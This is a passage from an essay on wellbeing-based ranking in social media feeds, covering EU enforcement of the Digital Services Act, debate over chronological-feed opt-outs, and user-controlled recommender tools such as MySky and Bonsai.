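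TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026). On 10 July the Commission made a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook. *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, takes this as confirmation that persuasive design remains an enforcement priority for the Commission.

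A preliminary finding is an accusation, which the company can answer before any ruling. The first fine under the DSA, €120 million for X in December 2025, concerned transparency rather than wellbeing. The failings included a misleading "blue checkmark" and an inadequate archive of adverts (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the changes the Commission suggested for TikTok include switching off infinite scroll, introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. The Chinese experiment is a reason to test the night-time breaks carefully. A break that stops the feed might work, but users could treat a friendly video about sleep as another video to watch.

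The DSA pushes platforms to find out how they affect wellbeing, while the GDPR makes it risky to estimate anyone's mental state. A platform can largely satisfy both laws by surveying random samples of consenting users and comparing the averages for different versions of its feed, which doesn't require a wellbeing score for each user.

### Who sets the aim?

A company that ranks by wellbeing decides what is good for its users, and sometimes overrules what they want. For example, a man who likes to spend Friday evenings on celebrity gossip may find his feed filled with woodland walks because a model predicts that he will be glad of them later. He didn't ask for this and may not know about it. The charge of paternalism is more serious here than it would be against a friend who told him to get out more, because the friend knows him and the model is often wrong about individuals.

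Defenders of such systems reply that every feed has an aim. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion newsletter, 2026) states that "there are no neutral recommender systems". Ranking by engagement optimises for clicks and viewing time, goals the user didn't choose either. Even a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often.

It's true that a formula without wellbeing still influences users, but that doesn't justify a company in choosing any aim it likes. Engagement ranking at least responds to what the man does, whereas a wellbeing ranking can treat his clicks as mistakes to correct. A wellbeing term is therefore easier to justify when it only decides between posts he would like about equally, and when he knows about it and can turn it off.

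### Would an off switch make people happier?

Australia has been considering a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, argued against the idea at a press briefing in September 2026, during the government's consultation. In *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, Constantin (2026) reports his claim that on a chronological feed engagement can fall by as much as 50% and satisfaction scores drop sharply. Mosseri said that companies, brands and publishers fill the feed and posts from friends get lost. In *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*, Schoon (2026) quotes him as saying that "the average user experience gets much worse".

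Constantin objects that the bill is meant to reduce time on the platform, so what Mosseri warns of would be a success. This fairly answers the engagement figure but not the claim about satisfaction, which would matter to users if it is right. Constantin takes the point about brands more seriously, but adds that professional accounts post so much partly because the ranked feed rewarded them for it.

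Independent evidence suggests a smaller loss. Twitter users wanted the algorithm's posts only slightly more than chronological ones, and switching X users between the two feeds had no significant effect on their wellbeing. Instagram may differ, because its users follow more shops and celebrities. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's 2020 tests, in which time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. These falls are also smaller than Mosseri's upper figure, although the feeds tested were only partly chronological.

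Letting people choose a chronological feed can also affect satisfaction differently from switching them to one. If a company switches a random group of users, average satisfaction includes everyone who dislikes the change. Suppose 80% of users would lose one point of satisfaction on a chronological feed and 20% would gain one. Switching everybody would lower the average by 0.6 points, but the average would rise by 0.2 if only the 20% who benefit switched. So even if Mosseri is right about the average user, the option could still be worth having.

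Australia's plan was still a proposal in late October, when *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported further opposition from Mosseri and the commentator Michael Shellenberger. The United States got an opt-out first, but *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* (Bell, 2026) points out that adults can't use it. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the opt-out as the first change under Meta's settlement over social media harms. An expert quoted by Scimex (2026) put the settlement at US$17 billion and doubted that anyone outside Meta could measure whether it works.

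### Letting users state their own goals

A company could also let users tell the recommender what they want from it, rather than choosing the aim itself or switching ranking off. Three recent systems do this in different ways.

On 13 October 2026, Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe their interests in their own words. According to Trattner, a language model interprets what they write, and recommendations can change within the same session. But Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals, so an instruction can lose its effect.

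Suppose a woman asks for fewer disaster videos, and the system responds by subtracting 0.10 from their ranking scores. A disaster video that would have scored 0.30 now scores 0.20, below a local news story at 0.25. After an earthquake, she watches several videos about it, and the system raises its prediction for such videos to 0.40. Even with the deduction, they now score 0.30 and rank above the local news again, although her request is still in place.

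Trattner proposes that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated time unless the user changes it. People should also be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest, and the platform should explain what it will recommend instead. The platform could still adapt its response to softer requests, such as "show less", based on behaviour. In its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, the European Commission already recommends that feedback have lasting effects, but the guidelines are voluntary.

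MySky, a feed for Bluesky, in effect lets users choose λ, the weight that a platform would normally set. It predicts how engaging each post will be and scores how constructive it is, rewarding qualities such as reasoning, curiosity and compassion. Users adjust the balance between the two with a slider. They can also change where the posts come from and ask why a particular one appeared. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that more than 60,000 people were using MySky by the end of August 2026.

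Showing people more constructive posts doesn't necessarily make them happier. When the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, on which MySky builds, ranked constructive posts higher and toxic ones lower, political hostility fell but wellbeing didn't change. MySky is therefore more useful for addressing concerns about paternalism than for determining what is good for people.

Bonsai, from Princeton University, gives users the most control. A user describes the feed they want, and a language model turns the description into a list of sources and rules for what to include. The model then scores posts against the description, and the user decides how much relevance, recency and popularity should count. Users can inspect and edit every step.

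El Malki and colleagues tested Bonsai with 15 Bluesky users, who built 36 feeds over several weeks. Fifteen of the feeds included instructions to leave something out. One participant asked for no "outrage-farming content", and another wanted to avoid sad, rude or polarising posts. Some participants were relieved that their likes and replies no longer affected what they saw next. Ignoring replies would also remove the problem of angry replies on X.

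Stating a goal was hard work. Four participants put in a lot of effort and found it worthwhile, and five were content after a few edits. The first feed disappointed the other six, who gave up on it or built a different one. Some participants couldn't put their wishes into words, such as one who wanted a feed to match their sense of humour. Another wanted to see less of a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when other people had to live through it. Several wanted to combine written goals with examples of posts they liked.

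The study had fifteen volunteers, enough to show what such a tool is like to use but not how many people would want one. It also didn't measure whether anyone's wellbeing improved. Users' stated goals can also be harmful, as when someone with an eating disorder asks for dieting videos. A platform that overrides such a goal is again deciding what is good for its users, though most people would probably want it to.

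Many users will never write a description or move a slider, and as Trattner notes, better controls can't replace safe defaults for them. Somebody still has to choose those defaults. To help choose them, a platform could start new users at random slider positions and check some months later where they had moved them. If most people moved towards a similar balance, that would be a reasonable default. If they left the sliders where they started, the company would in practice still be choosing for them.
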